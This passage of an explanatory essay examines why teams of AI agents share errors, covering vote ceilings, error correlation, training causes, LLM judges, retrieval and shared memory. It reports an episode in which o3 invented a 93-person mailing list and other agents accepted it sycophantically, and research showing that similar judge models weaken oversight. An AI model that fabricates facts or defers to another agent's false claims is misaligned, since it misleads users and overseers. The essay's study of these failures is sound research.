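| 3 to 2 | 25.6% | 80.0% | 2.6% | 94.1% |
| All votes | 100% | 94.2% | 100% | 84.8% |

The odds that one agent's answer is right are four to one. If the agents are independent, each further agreement multiplies the odds by four, so the odds are 1,024 to one when five agents agree. With the shared failures, they are only 4.2 to one. An editor who assumes independence will think a unanimous answer is wrong about one time in a thousand, when it is wrong about one time in five.

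The second team's unanimous answers are its least reliable. If any agent dissents, the question isn't one on which they all fail, so even a three-to-two majority deserves more trust than full agreement. This depends on the example's assumption that a shared misconception catches either every agent or none. If it usually caught four agents out of five, a four-to-one vote would be suspect too. Still, a designer who treats disagreement as a fault and keeps adjusting the agents until it disappears may be losing the best available evidence about which answers to trust.

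The editor can't detect shared failures from how often the agents agree. Five independent agents that were each right 95% of the time would be unanimous on 77.4% of questions, almost exactly as often as the team with shared failures. About one in 2.5 million of their unanimous answers would be wrong. Someone has to give the teams questions with known answers to tell them apart.

Two agents that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same wrong answer, but a date can be wrong in many ways. If five independent fact-checkers all misdated the flood, they would be unlikely to choose the same year, so agreement on one year would be even stronger evidence than the table suggests. For the same reason, when several agents agree on a wrong date, the most likely explanation is that something led them all to it.

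### The ceiling on any vote

In the team with shared failures, a majority of three is right 84.2% of the time and a majority of five 84.8%. Adding more agents brings the majority's accuracy closer to 85% but never past it. Chen proves that a similar limit applies to every method that picks one of the members' answers.

The all-wrong rate is the share of questions that every member gets wrong. Any method that outputs one member's answer must also get those questions wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 minus the all-wrong rate. A perfect judge, who picked the right answer whenever at least one member gave it, would reach that limit exactly.

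The ceiling applies however clever the method is. It covers weighted votes, routers (programs that choose a model for each question) and cascades, in which a cheap model answers first and the question passes to a stronger one if the first answer seems uncertain. It also covers debates that end with the team adopting an answer one of its members gave.

The proof also shows that a team's gain over its best member can be no larger than the share of questions that the best member gets wrong and another member gets right. For five agents with shared failures, this limit is five percentage points, and a majority vote gains nearly all of it, so a smarter voting rule could add little. For the five independent agents, the limit is almost twenty points, and a majority vote gains about fourteen.

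A team can get past the ceiling only by producing an answer that none of its members gave. Averaging can do this when some estimates are too high and others too low. Discussion might too, if a colleague's question leads an agent to check the parish records and change its answer to 1935. A vote taken after the discussion would still have a ceiling, set by the new answers.

Chen recommends measuring the all-wrong rate before spending money on a system for combining models, and goes on to measure it for 67 models. This requires only a set of graded questions and a count of those that every model missed. Such questions can be rare, however. A team with an all-wrong rate of 3% has about a one-in-twenty chance of showing no such failures on a 100-question test, so finding none on a short test is weak reassurance.

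### What pairs of agents cannot reveal

Researchers more often report the correlation between two models' errors, averaged over all pairs in a team. This is easier to estimate than the all-wrong rate, because two models fail together much more often than ten do. It is not enough when the team votes, but it is enough when the team averages numerical answers, because the variance of an average depends only on the individual variances and the pairwise correlations.

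Chen shows this with two possible teams of three models. In the version below, the questions come in four equally common types.

| Question type | Who is wrong in the first team | Who is wrong in the second team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both teams, each model is wrong on half the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter. Two independent models with this accuracy would fail together equally often, so the errors of every pair are uncorrelated. Yet the three models in the first team are never all wrong on the same question, while those in the second are all wrong on 25% of questions. Judged only by pairs, both teams would look like three independent models, which would all be wrong on 12.5% of questions.

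The accuracy of the two teams' majority votes differs by just as much, but in the opposite direction. The first team's majority is right only on questions of type 1, or 25% of the time, while the second team's is right on everything else, or 75% of the time. A low all-wrong rate means that at least one agent usually has the right answer, but the vote can still be wrong because that agent can be outvoted, as usually happens in the first team. A judge who could spot the right answer would do perfectly with the first team, but an editor who can only count votes would do better with the second.

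These teams are contrived, but less extreme cases have the same problem. Kaniovski takes three jurors who are each right 75% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2 between every pair. If they were independent, their majority would be right 84.4% of the time. With the correlation, it may be right anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time, depending on how the three behave as a group. The jury can therefore do better than an independent one, but it can also do worse than a single juror, so even the modest part of Condorcet's theorem can fail when the correlation is fairly mild. Kaniovski tries three standard ways of filling in the missing information about the group and gets 78.8%, 80.4% and 84.4%, the last of which matches the independent jury.

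Extrapolating from pairs becomes riskier as teams grow. One common method assumes that a hidden factor, such as a question's difficulty, varies smoothly and raises or lowers every model's chance of error. Chen compares this with a model like the one in the five-agent example, where every agent gets certain questions wrong. The two models can give identical results for pairs. As more agents join, however, the rate at which all of them are wrong falls towards zero under the smooth factor but stays at or above 15% in the five-agent example. Someone who tested the agents in pairs and then deployed fifty might therefore expect almost no joint failures, when all fifty would fail together on about one question in seven.

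### Why the spread of estimates helps, and when it doesn't

Averages have a better reputation than votes, partly because of an example from a fair in England, where 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The scientist Francis Galton calculated that their average guess was 1,197 pounds. According to Sunstein, the ox weighed 1,198 pounds.

An exact rule connects the error of an average to the errors of the people behind it. It holds for any set of estimates, correlated or not:

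squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − spread.

The spread is the average squared difference between the estimates and their mean. The rule follows from splitting each member's error into two parts, the difference between the member's estimate and the group's mean, and the difference between that mean and the truth. Squaring the sum of these parts and averaging over the members gives the spread plus the group's squared error. The cross terms cancel because differences from a mean add up to zero. People often call this rule the diversity prediction theorem.

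For example, three agents estimate how many houses a flood damaged, and the true number is 100. Their estimates are 80, 110 and 140, which average 110. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 1,600, with an average of 700. Their squared distances from 110 are 900, 0 and 900, with an average of 600. The squared error of the group's average is 100, which is 700 minus 600.

Because spread can't be negative, the squared error of the group's average estimate is never larger than the members' average squared error, though it may be larger than the best member's. More spread would always reduce the group's error if the members' own errors stayed the same, but changing an estimate usually changes both the spread and the members' errors, as a few variations show.

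| Estimates (truth is 100) | Average | Members' average squared error | Spread | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108, 110, 112 | 110 | 102.7 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 80, 110, 140 | 110 | 700 | 600 | 100 |
| 80, 110, 110 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 80, 110, 170 | 120 | 1,800 | 1,400 | 400 |

The agents in the second row are far more varied than those in the first, but their average is no better because their individual errors have grown by exactly as much as their spread. In the third row, variety helps because the low estimate offsets the two high ones. The last row has the most spread and the worst average. A new estimate helps when it moves the average towards the truth, but a designer who doesn't know the truth can't tell from the spread alone whether that has happened.

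Combined guesses can be badly wrong, as an informal poll at the University of Chicago Law School shows. Sunstein reports that faculty members guessed the weight of the fuel that powers a space shuttle, which is four million pounds. Their median guess was 200,000 pounds, and one enormous guess pulled the mean up to nearly 56 million. The group was diverse, but hardly anyone in it knew anything about rocket fuel.

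The rule also fits the formula for correlated estimates. At a correlation of 0.5, the spread among ten agents averages 45% of one agent's variance, which leaves the group with the other 55%. As the correlation rises, the estimates bunch together and there is less spread to subtract. Lowering the correlation therefore helps if the new agents are as accurate as the old ones, which a designer has to check.

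Votes need the same check. If an agent that is right 90% of the time votes with two independent agents that are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats unequal competence as the main threat to the idea that bigger groups are better, since outvoting individual errors has to make up for the new members' weaker judgement. Here it doesn't, even though the three agents' errors are independent, so the charity would do better to ask the first agent alone.

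## Errors that models share before they interact

To decide how much to trust five matching answers, the charity's editor needs to know how often real models get the same questions wrong. That depends heavily on how developers build the models, before any agent receives a question.

### Why models resemble one another

The most obvious cause of shared error is running several copies of one base model. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and software then picks a word at random according to those probabilities. Copies given the same input have identical probabilities, so their answers differ only because of the random picks. If the base model has a 90% chance of answering 1953 when asked the year of the flood, five copies will all give that year 59% of the time, and a majority will give it 99% of the time. This cause can be established from how the models generate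 text, but experiments can show how large its effect is.

Models from different companies may be alike because they learned from much of the same text. If a wrong date appears on dozens of websites, every developer that collects those sites passes the date on to its model. Outsiders can't check how much the collections overlap, because companies often keep them secret. Experiments with smaller prediction models show that sharing more training data reliably makes outcomes more uniform. The same explanation is plausible for the leading language models but still a conjecture.

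After a model learns to predict text, its developer usually tunes it on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. An answer that most people like slightly better can crowd out the rest. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) compared models' output with the kind of material they had learned from and found that the output was much narrower. For example, models wrote only positive reviews of books that had received mixed ones. The narrowing was worse in preference-tuned models. It was sometimes useful, since the models also wrote efficient code more often. The comparison is approximate because it doesn't cover the models' full training data, but other work has reached similar conclusions. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews the research and finds that studies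 most consistently attribute the narrowing to post-training, the stage that includes preference tuning.

That is fairly good evidence that tuning makes each model's answers less varied. It doesn't show that tuning makes different models alike, because two companies could narrow their models towards different answers. The models would converge if the companies' raters had similar tastes, which seems likely but is harder to establish.

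Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, some deliberately because such text is cheap, and others by accident because the web is full of it. *Narrowing the Horizon* cites several studies in which this made a model's output less diverse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that the damage is smaller when the models differ from one another. Its experiments vary the number of distinct models, which would be far too expensive with systems the size of ChatGPT or Claude. It is an open question whether training on model-written text explains why today's commercial models resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) lists this and shared data sources as possible explanations, and leaves the cause to later research.

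Finally, designers often give every agent nearly the same instructions, a cause that is easy to test by rewording the prompt. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt gave language models four variations of a prompt and found that rewording produced some diversity even in the predictions of a single model. But Wu and colleagues found that changing the prompt did not eliminate the narrowing they had measured. Identical instructions therefore make agents more alike, but rewording them does not remove the other causes.

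### How often models give the same wrong answer

Researchers can measure how alike models are without knowing the cause. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. The data came from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their test scores. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, ran one, and Stanford University ran the other, called Helm. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. They left out the other questions so that two good models wouldn't count as alike just because both answered correctly.

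| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

The rate of agreement expected from random choice is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while Helm's have four. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than expected.

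Some of the pairs that agreed most were related models. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which was a version of the other that could also process images, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer, and these two gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the total. A designer who used both models to get a second opinion would have gained almost nothing.

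Kim and colleagues then estimated how much of this agreement was associated with features that two models shared. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and a shared base architecture, the design underlying the model, added 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. By their estimates, two Helm models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points. A designer who changes supplier may therefore gain less independence than it seems, if the new model is as good as the old one. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, also report that models from different families often have the same blind spots.

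Part of the link between accuracy and shared error could come from mistakes in the tests' answer keys. If the key is wrong on a question, two models that both give the correct answer will appear to have made the same mistake. This would inflate the figures for shared error most among the best models, because they make the fewest real errors.

### Measuring similarity with probabilities

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more detailed measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). CAPA uses the probabilities that models assign to each option, rather than only their top answers. A model that puts a 51% probability on one option and 49% on another is barely different from a model with those numbers reversed, but counting only their top answers would show complete disagreement.

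The calculation starts with observed agreement. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the results. This is the chance that the models would match if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. CAPA then compares the average over all questions with the agreement that two unrelated models of the same ability would reach:

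CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models answer questions with four options, and each puts an average probability of 80% on the right one. If the models were unrelated, they would agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on a wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, assuming each spread its remaining 20% evenly over the three wrong options. Chance agreement is the sum, 65.3%. If the two models actually agree 74% of the time, CAPA is (74 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or 0.25. A score of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would, and a score of 1 means they always agree.

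Using this measure, Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of popular models become more similar as the models become more capable. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with a different measure, which makes it more credible. Both teams tested models that are now well over a year old. If the trend has continued, today's models make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

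Even with such a trend, teams of better models could fail together less often. Two weak models might each be wrong on 40% of questions, both be wrong on 25%, and give the same wrong answer on half of those, or 12.5% of all questions. Two strong models might each be wrong on 10%, both be wrong on 9%, and give the same wrong answer on nine-tenths of those, or 8.1% of all questions. The strong pair is safer to use, but agreement between its models is weaker evidence that an answer is right. Agreement lowers the risk of error from 40% to about 22% for the weak pair, but only from 10% to about 8% for the strong pair.

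### The problem of hard questions

Two models may both get a question wrong simply because it is hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed leaderboard data to account for question difficulty. Nikhil Garg had also worked on the study of correlated errors, so he was partly testing his own earlier result.

The analysis used item response theory, a method from educational testing that models the chance of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. After adjusting for difficulty, most estimates of excess agreement shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

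This falls short of a refutation because the method treats each answer option as a separate item with its own difficulty. A wrong option that many models choose therefore counts as difficult, and their agreement on it no longer looks surprising. Whether that is reasonable depends on why they choose it. The option may be one that would mislead any reader, or the models may all have learned the same falsehood, and their answers alone can't show which.

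The result also depends heavily on which models the researcher includes. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models looked almost unrelated, because the method treated any question they all got wrong as hard. The similarity reappeared as they added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any pattern of right and wrong answers look independent, so there is no neutral figure for how much models have in common beyond what one should expect.

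The charity's editor can ignore most of this dispute, because five wrong votes are equally misleading whether the agents missed a date that was hard to find or shared a misconception. The difference matters more to a designer looking for a remedy. A model with different training might avoid a shared misconception, but it will probably fail too if the evidence itself is difficult to interpret.

### Models that judge similar models

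Developers often use one model to grade another because human graders are slow and expensive. The charity might add a sixth agent to grade the work of the first five. If the sixth agent has learned the same wrong date, it will mark their mistake as correct.

Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated more accurate models because it rejected their right answers wherever its own was wrong. Scores were often inflated most for models from the judge's own company.

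Goel and colleagues looked for favouritism beyond a single company, using nine judges and 39 models. The models answered 8,707 difficult questions, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. Goel and colleagues calculated similarity from the multiple-choice answers, and each judge marked the written answers right or wrong without seeing the official solution. One judge, a large Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's written answers correct, compared with 67% for a large Llama model. On the multiple-choice version, however, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

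Across all the judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the mark it received averaged 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because a good judge tends to resemble good models and should give them high marks. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge. Excluding a model from judging its own work is therefore not enough, because a different model may have the same blind spots.

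Similarity also affects how much one model can learn from another. In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones. A stronger model improved more when it differed more from the weaker one, probably because each had knowledge that the other lacked.

### Similar choices when no answer is correct

Agents also write, plan and name things, tasks that may have many good answers. Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They chose 100, ranging from requests for slogans to hypothetical questions, and had each model answer each one 50 times. The main comparison covered 25 models, with settings that allowed a good deal of randomness.

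The researchers compared responses by turning each one into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two texts with nearly the same meaning have a similarity close to 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request was above 0.8. Responses from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. A DeepSeek model and an OpenAI model both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. In another test, most of the models' metaphors for time compared it to a river.

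These similarities are less striking when compared with a fairer baseline. Jiang and colleagues noted that randomly paired responses score only 0.1 to 0.2, but most of those pairs answer different requests, so they have little reason to be alike. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity between responses that answer the same request with clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them score above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in the comparable test by Jiang and colleagues. That leaves some similarity to explain, but considerably less than the first comparison suggested.

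Jiang and colleagues saw two main groups of metaphors for time in a chart, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed this description. They had a language model label responses from the original study, and 90% mentioned a river while only 3% mentioned weaving. The correction makes the metaphors look less varied, though time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer's team tried.

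People might choose the river too, since the comparison is ancient, but neither study has a human sample to test this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. However, Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett's study of creative tasks, in which models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that better instructions helped somewhat. Responses became more varied when models were told to act as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid whatever metaphor most models would choose. Among responses with one identifiable idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4, which could be chance, so much of the new variety may have been in the wording.

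Jiang and colleagues also tested whether models can recognise several answers as equally good. They collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people assessing each response or pair of responses, and compared these with scores from language models and from reward models, which developers use to score answers during preference tuning. The scores matched human judgements less well when people rated the answers about equally or disagreed about them. Some of that drop would happen with any judge, because correlations weaken when the answers differ little in quality. But preference tuning could reduce variety if a reward model consistently prefers one of two equally good answers, because models tuned with it would learn to stop giving the other.

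Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has seen agents make identical choices while working. In one experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents running on one model started building a game at the same time. Each had to name its branch, a separate line of work within a shared software project, and 18 picked "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another group was asked to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile its own code.

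Duplicate titles are harmless, but when agents all make the same poor decision, the whole system can fail. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. The agents flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second, and in one run it received 2.4 million requests and accepted only 117. These examples were selected, and no people did the same tasks for comparison. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all run on Claude.

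### When many people use the same algorithm

People usually worry about AI monoculture because a single shock could hurt everyone at once, just as one disease can ruin farmers who all plant the same crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan found that monoculture can do damage even without such a shock. Sharing an algorithm "can reduce the overall quality of the decisions" that a group makes, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what any one member would otherwise use.

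A small example shows how everyone might end up worse off. Two employers each want to hire one person, and one applicant is outstanding. A coin toss decides which employer chooses first. Each employer can use its own recruiter, who has an independent 50% chance of spotting the outstanding applicant, or an algorithm that both can buy, which has a 70% chance. A recruiter or algorithm that fails to spot her ranks her last. The table gives an employer's chance of hiring her.

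| | Other employer uses its recruiter | Other employer uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Employer uses its recruiter | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Employer uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

The algorithm is the better choice for each employer, whatever the other does. But if both choose it, each has a 35% chance of hiring her, compared with 37.5% if both had kept their recruiters. This is because a second recruiter may spot her after the first has missed her, while a mistake by the shared algorithm rules her out for both employers.

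The designer of an AI team can make a mistake by using the most accurate model for every agent. Two independent agents that are each right half the time will produce at least one right answer 75% of the time, while two agents that are right 70% of the time but always give the same answer will do so only 70% of the time. A judge that is good at recognizing right answers could therefore do better with the less accurate pair.

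The loss in the example is small, and some economists' models suggest that it usually is. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in one type of hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the harm is modest when firms can choose rationally whether to adopt the common system. In its simulations, firms did best when they all used the same combination of several algorithms. Separate algorithms came a close second, and a single shared algorithm did worst. The benefit came from having many independent estimates of each applicant, which firms could get even when they all used the same combination.

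Critics of monoculture also fear that some people will be rejected by every employer. Kim and colleagues simulated this with real CVs and job descriptions. Each of 20 firms picked a language model at random, used it to rank applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. That share would have been about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random, and 75% if they had all used one model. Some applicants may have suited none of the jobs, so not every exclusion was necessarily a mistake. Some of the firms would also have picked the same model by chance.

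Gorecki and Hardt tested this fear more broadly. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* covers 50 language models, from small open-source ones to leading commercial systems, on six prediction tasks. It compares monoculture with the opposite worry, that equally accurate models may disagree so much that a person's fate depends on which one a firm uses. Each worry had some support, but neither described the results well. The models were similar, yet they seldom shut the same person out with no recourse. These results count against the idea that many models amount to a single decision-maker, but they do not refute the evidence of shared errors.

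Models can be quite similar without all failing the same person. Someone rejected by 49 models can still be accepted by a 50th, but a team of five is less likely to include a model that decides differently.

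## When agents read the same sources and withhold what only they know

Five models from five companies would all misdate the flood if they relied on the same local-history website and it had the wrong date. Relying on a shared source is the closest AI teams come to Sunstein's cocoon, because the information is narrow however varied the models are. A team can also miss a fact that only one agent knows if that agent never shares it.

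### One document, many confirmations

Many agents use retrieval, in which software searches the web or a private collection before the model answers and adds the best matches to the model's input. Retrieval supplies facts the model never learned in training, but it also makes the answer depend on which documents the search returns.

More documents help mainly when they differ. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) reports tests in which models of several sizes received extra documents. Five documents of different kinds raised the share of correct answers by 11 to 24 percentage points, and the smallest model gained most. Duplicates helped less, and reworded copies helped about as much as exact ones.

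In a team, each copy can come back as a separate report, and whoever combines the reports may count them as separate evidence. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, measured how much overconfidence this causes. A small language model read short memos about invented companies and estimated each company's quarterly revenue. The estimates varied because the arithmetic took a few steps. Bara had also built a random error into each memo. Bara then combined the estimates as if they were independent and calculated a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time.

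| Reports | Separate memos behind them | How often the range contained the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 94.0% |
| 16 | 1 | 40.0% |
| 32 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 16 | 16 | 92.7% |

Thirty-two reports on one memo produced a narrow range that missed the true figure almost three times in four. This problem did not occur with sixteen reports on sixteen different memos.

Rereading a memo does help a little. Suppose the memo's own error has variance M, each reader's mistakes have variance R, and the mistakes of any two readers have correlation g. The average of m readings then has an error variance of

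M + gR + (1 − g)R/m.

As with any correlated estimates, only the last term shrinks as readers are added. The first comes from the memo, and the second is the part of the misreading that all readers share. In Bara's tests g was about 0.72, presumably because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. For companies whose revenue averages 500, Bara's estimates imply a typical error of about 87 for a single reading. With unlimited readings, the error would fall to 50 if the readers' mistakes were independent, but only to 79 for copies of this model.

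When two agents' reports give the same answer, an editor can't reliably tell from reading them whether the second agent copied the first or worked separately. The answer deserves more trust if they worked separately.

Comparing the wording of agents' reports is a poor way to count the sources behind them. Bara tested software that treats similar reports as coming from one source. Rewording the reports changed the software's count by 1.4 on average, while raising the true number of sources from one to four changed it by only 0.04. Bara designed the rewording as a stress test, so ordinary reports may be easier to group by source. A log of the documents each agent opened is a better guide, though two different documents may draw on the same earlier source.

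### Traders that read the same documents

Shared documents can also make agents act alike. In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, a talk at a workshop on AI in finance, Song (2026) tested this with simulated cryptocurrency traders. Each trader retrieved documents before acting, and Song varied the fraction of documents the traders had in common (the overlap ratio) from 0 to 1. The traders saw the same minute-by-minute market data and worked under fixed, cautious risk limits. They could not communicate, so a rise in herding could only come from the documents.

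With no overlap, the average correlation between two traders' actions was 0.04, so seeing the same market data hardly aligned them. With complete overlap, it was 0.41. The traders' combined position also became more volatile and followed the market more closely, but individual traders did not consistently make more money.

When traders' positions are more correlated, their combined position swings more, even if each trader's own position varies no more than before. If ten traders hold positions that vary by the same amount and are as correlated as their actions were, the total typically swings 3.7 times as much as one trader's position at a correlation of 0.04, and 6.8 times as much at 0.41.

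Song's experiment can't show how herding would affect prices, because it was a backtest, which replays past prices. Even if the simulated traders all sold in the same minute, the next recorded price would be the same. In a real market, a rush of sell orders might push the price down and set off more selling, or other traders might see a bargain and buy. Song concludes that shared information can make a market fragile. The experiment supports the claim that shared information causes herding, but it doesn't test whether herding makes a market fragile.

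Other researchers have built artificial markets where language models trade with one another, and some of these markets produced bubble-like swings. But the evidence on herding is mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of language-model traders, cites Federal Reserve experiments in which such agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. The survey found no study that had applied the standard market-wide measures of herding to live trading by agents.

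Song's result and the Federal Reserve's are compatible because an agent that ignores the crowd will still move with it if its own information comes from the same documents everyone else has read.

### Shared memory and the 93-person contact list

Some teams have a shared memory, a store of notes that every agent can read and add to. It saves agents from repeating one another's work, but when one agent records a mistake, other agents can use it as a source.

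Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, ran teams of six agents through invented scenarios and varied the rule for admitting claims to the team's shared memory. Another agent then answered questions using only that memory. When the memory held one false belief and nothing to contradict it, this agent repeated the falsehood 97% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. Because the agent had no other source, the result is little evidence of how gullible the models are, but it does mean that such a team has to catch an error before it enters the shared memory.

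Storing a true belief alongside the false one helped a lot. The last agent then gave only the false answer in 15% of cases, though this rose to 42% when the store contained three or more false beliefs and only one true belief.

Keeping falsehoods out was harder. Rules that required two independent sources blocked word-for-word copies but admitted most reworded ones, and they also rejected about nine in ten true claims. A rule that relied on official sources worked much better, but when the researchers labelled a reworded falsehood as an official register entry, the last agent repeated it 70% of the time. Even a rule based on a perfect record of who had copied whom admitted nearly every falsehood that had a second, independent source.

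Reading one another's notes added few new errors in these tests. When the researchers stopped agents running on Claude Opus 5 from reading the store, the agents made about a quarter as many claims, but the number of false entries fell only from 28 to 27. The agents were mostly repeating falsehoods from the sources.

In the AI Village, a project run by AI Digest, the falsehood came from one of the agents. The project gives agents from several companies a computer each, internet access, a group chat and a long-term goal. In spring 2025, the goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. By the later stages, the team had four agents, running on OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Claude.

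AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". The empty file looked like the remains of a real list. All four agents spent four days trying to recover its contents, while people in the chat repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox, and produced a list of the agents and the project's help desk.

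Each agent in the Village writes its own memories, and according to AI Digest the agents tended to accept o3's claims and save them as facts. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* includes a staff member's message telling them that one agent had probably hallucinated the lost sign-ups "and then you all recorded it to your memory". An agent that checked its notes would therefore find what looked like its own recollection of the list. Searching for the list didn't correct the belief either, because an agent that thinks a file is lost expects not to find it.

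Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, blames "sycophantic agreement" for spreading the belief to every agent, and puts the time lost at more than eight hours. The team's mix of models from three companies did not stop the spread. But this is a single episode with no comparison group, and Tekofsky calls the Village's events existence proofs, which show that something can happen but not how often. Sharing information also helped some agents. In a gaming contest, those that copied others' choice of game scored higher than they would have alone.

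### Facts that stay with one agent

The false contact list spread to everyone, but true facts can fail to spread at all. The students choosing a president, for example, overlooked points that only one of them knew. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) built HiddenBench, a set of 65 such hidden profiles for AI agents.

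In one task, four agents choose between three places of refuge. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without much privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked its walking trails. Each agent has one further fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
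- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the right choice is North Hill, which also has a driveway. But an agent that knows the river's height and not about the dam, or the reverse, may not see why its information matters, so it has no obvious reason to share it.

The researchers designed three of the tasks, adapted five from experiments on people and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents usually solved it with all the facts and usually failed with only their own share of them. They then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time on average, but groups with the facts divided among them were right only 30.1% after discussion. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67%, while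 discussion did not improve GPT-5 Nano's results. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups would do.

To find the cause, the researchers varied the procedure for groups of GPT-4.1 agents on three of the tasks.

| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 23% |
| One agent summarises each round | 10% |
| Agents learn that others may hold different facts | 37% |
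| Instructions to share all information | 47% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts at the start | 97% |
| No discussion: a single agent has all the facts | 73% |

The agents could evidently use the facts once they had them. Li, Naito and Shirado conclude that agents fail to consider what others might know, and settle on an answer before anyone shares the missing facts. Summaries of what agents had already said did not help, so forgetting was not the main problem. Telling agents to share everything left accuracy far below the level reached with full disclosure, so many of them probably did not follow the instruction fully.

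That diagnosis rests on one model and three tasks, but the effect is large enough to be convincing for those. Agents can also easily share everything when each has eight short facts, but five agents that have each read hundreds of pages can't, so they have to judge what the others don't know.

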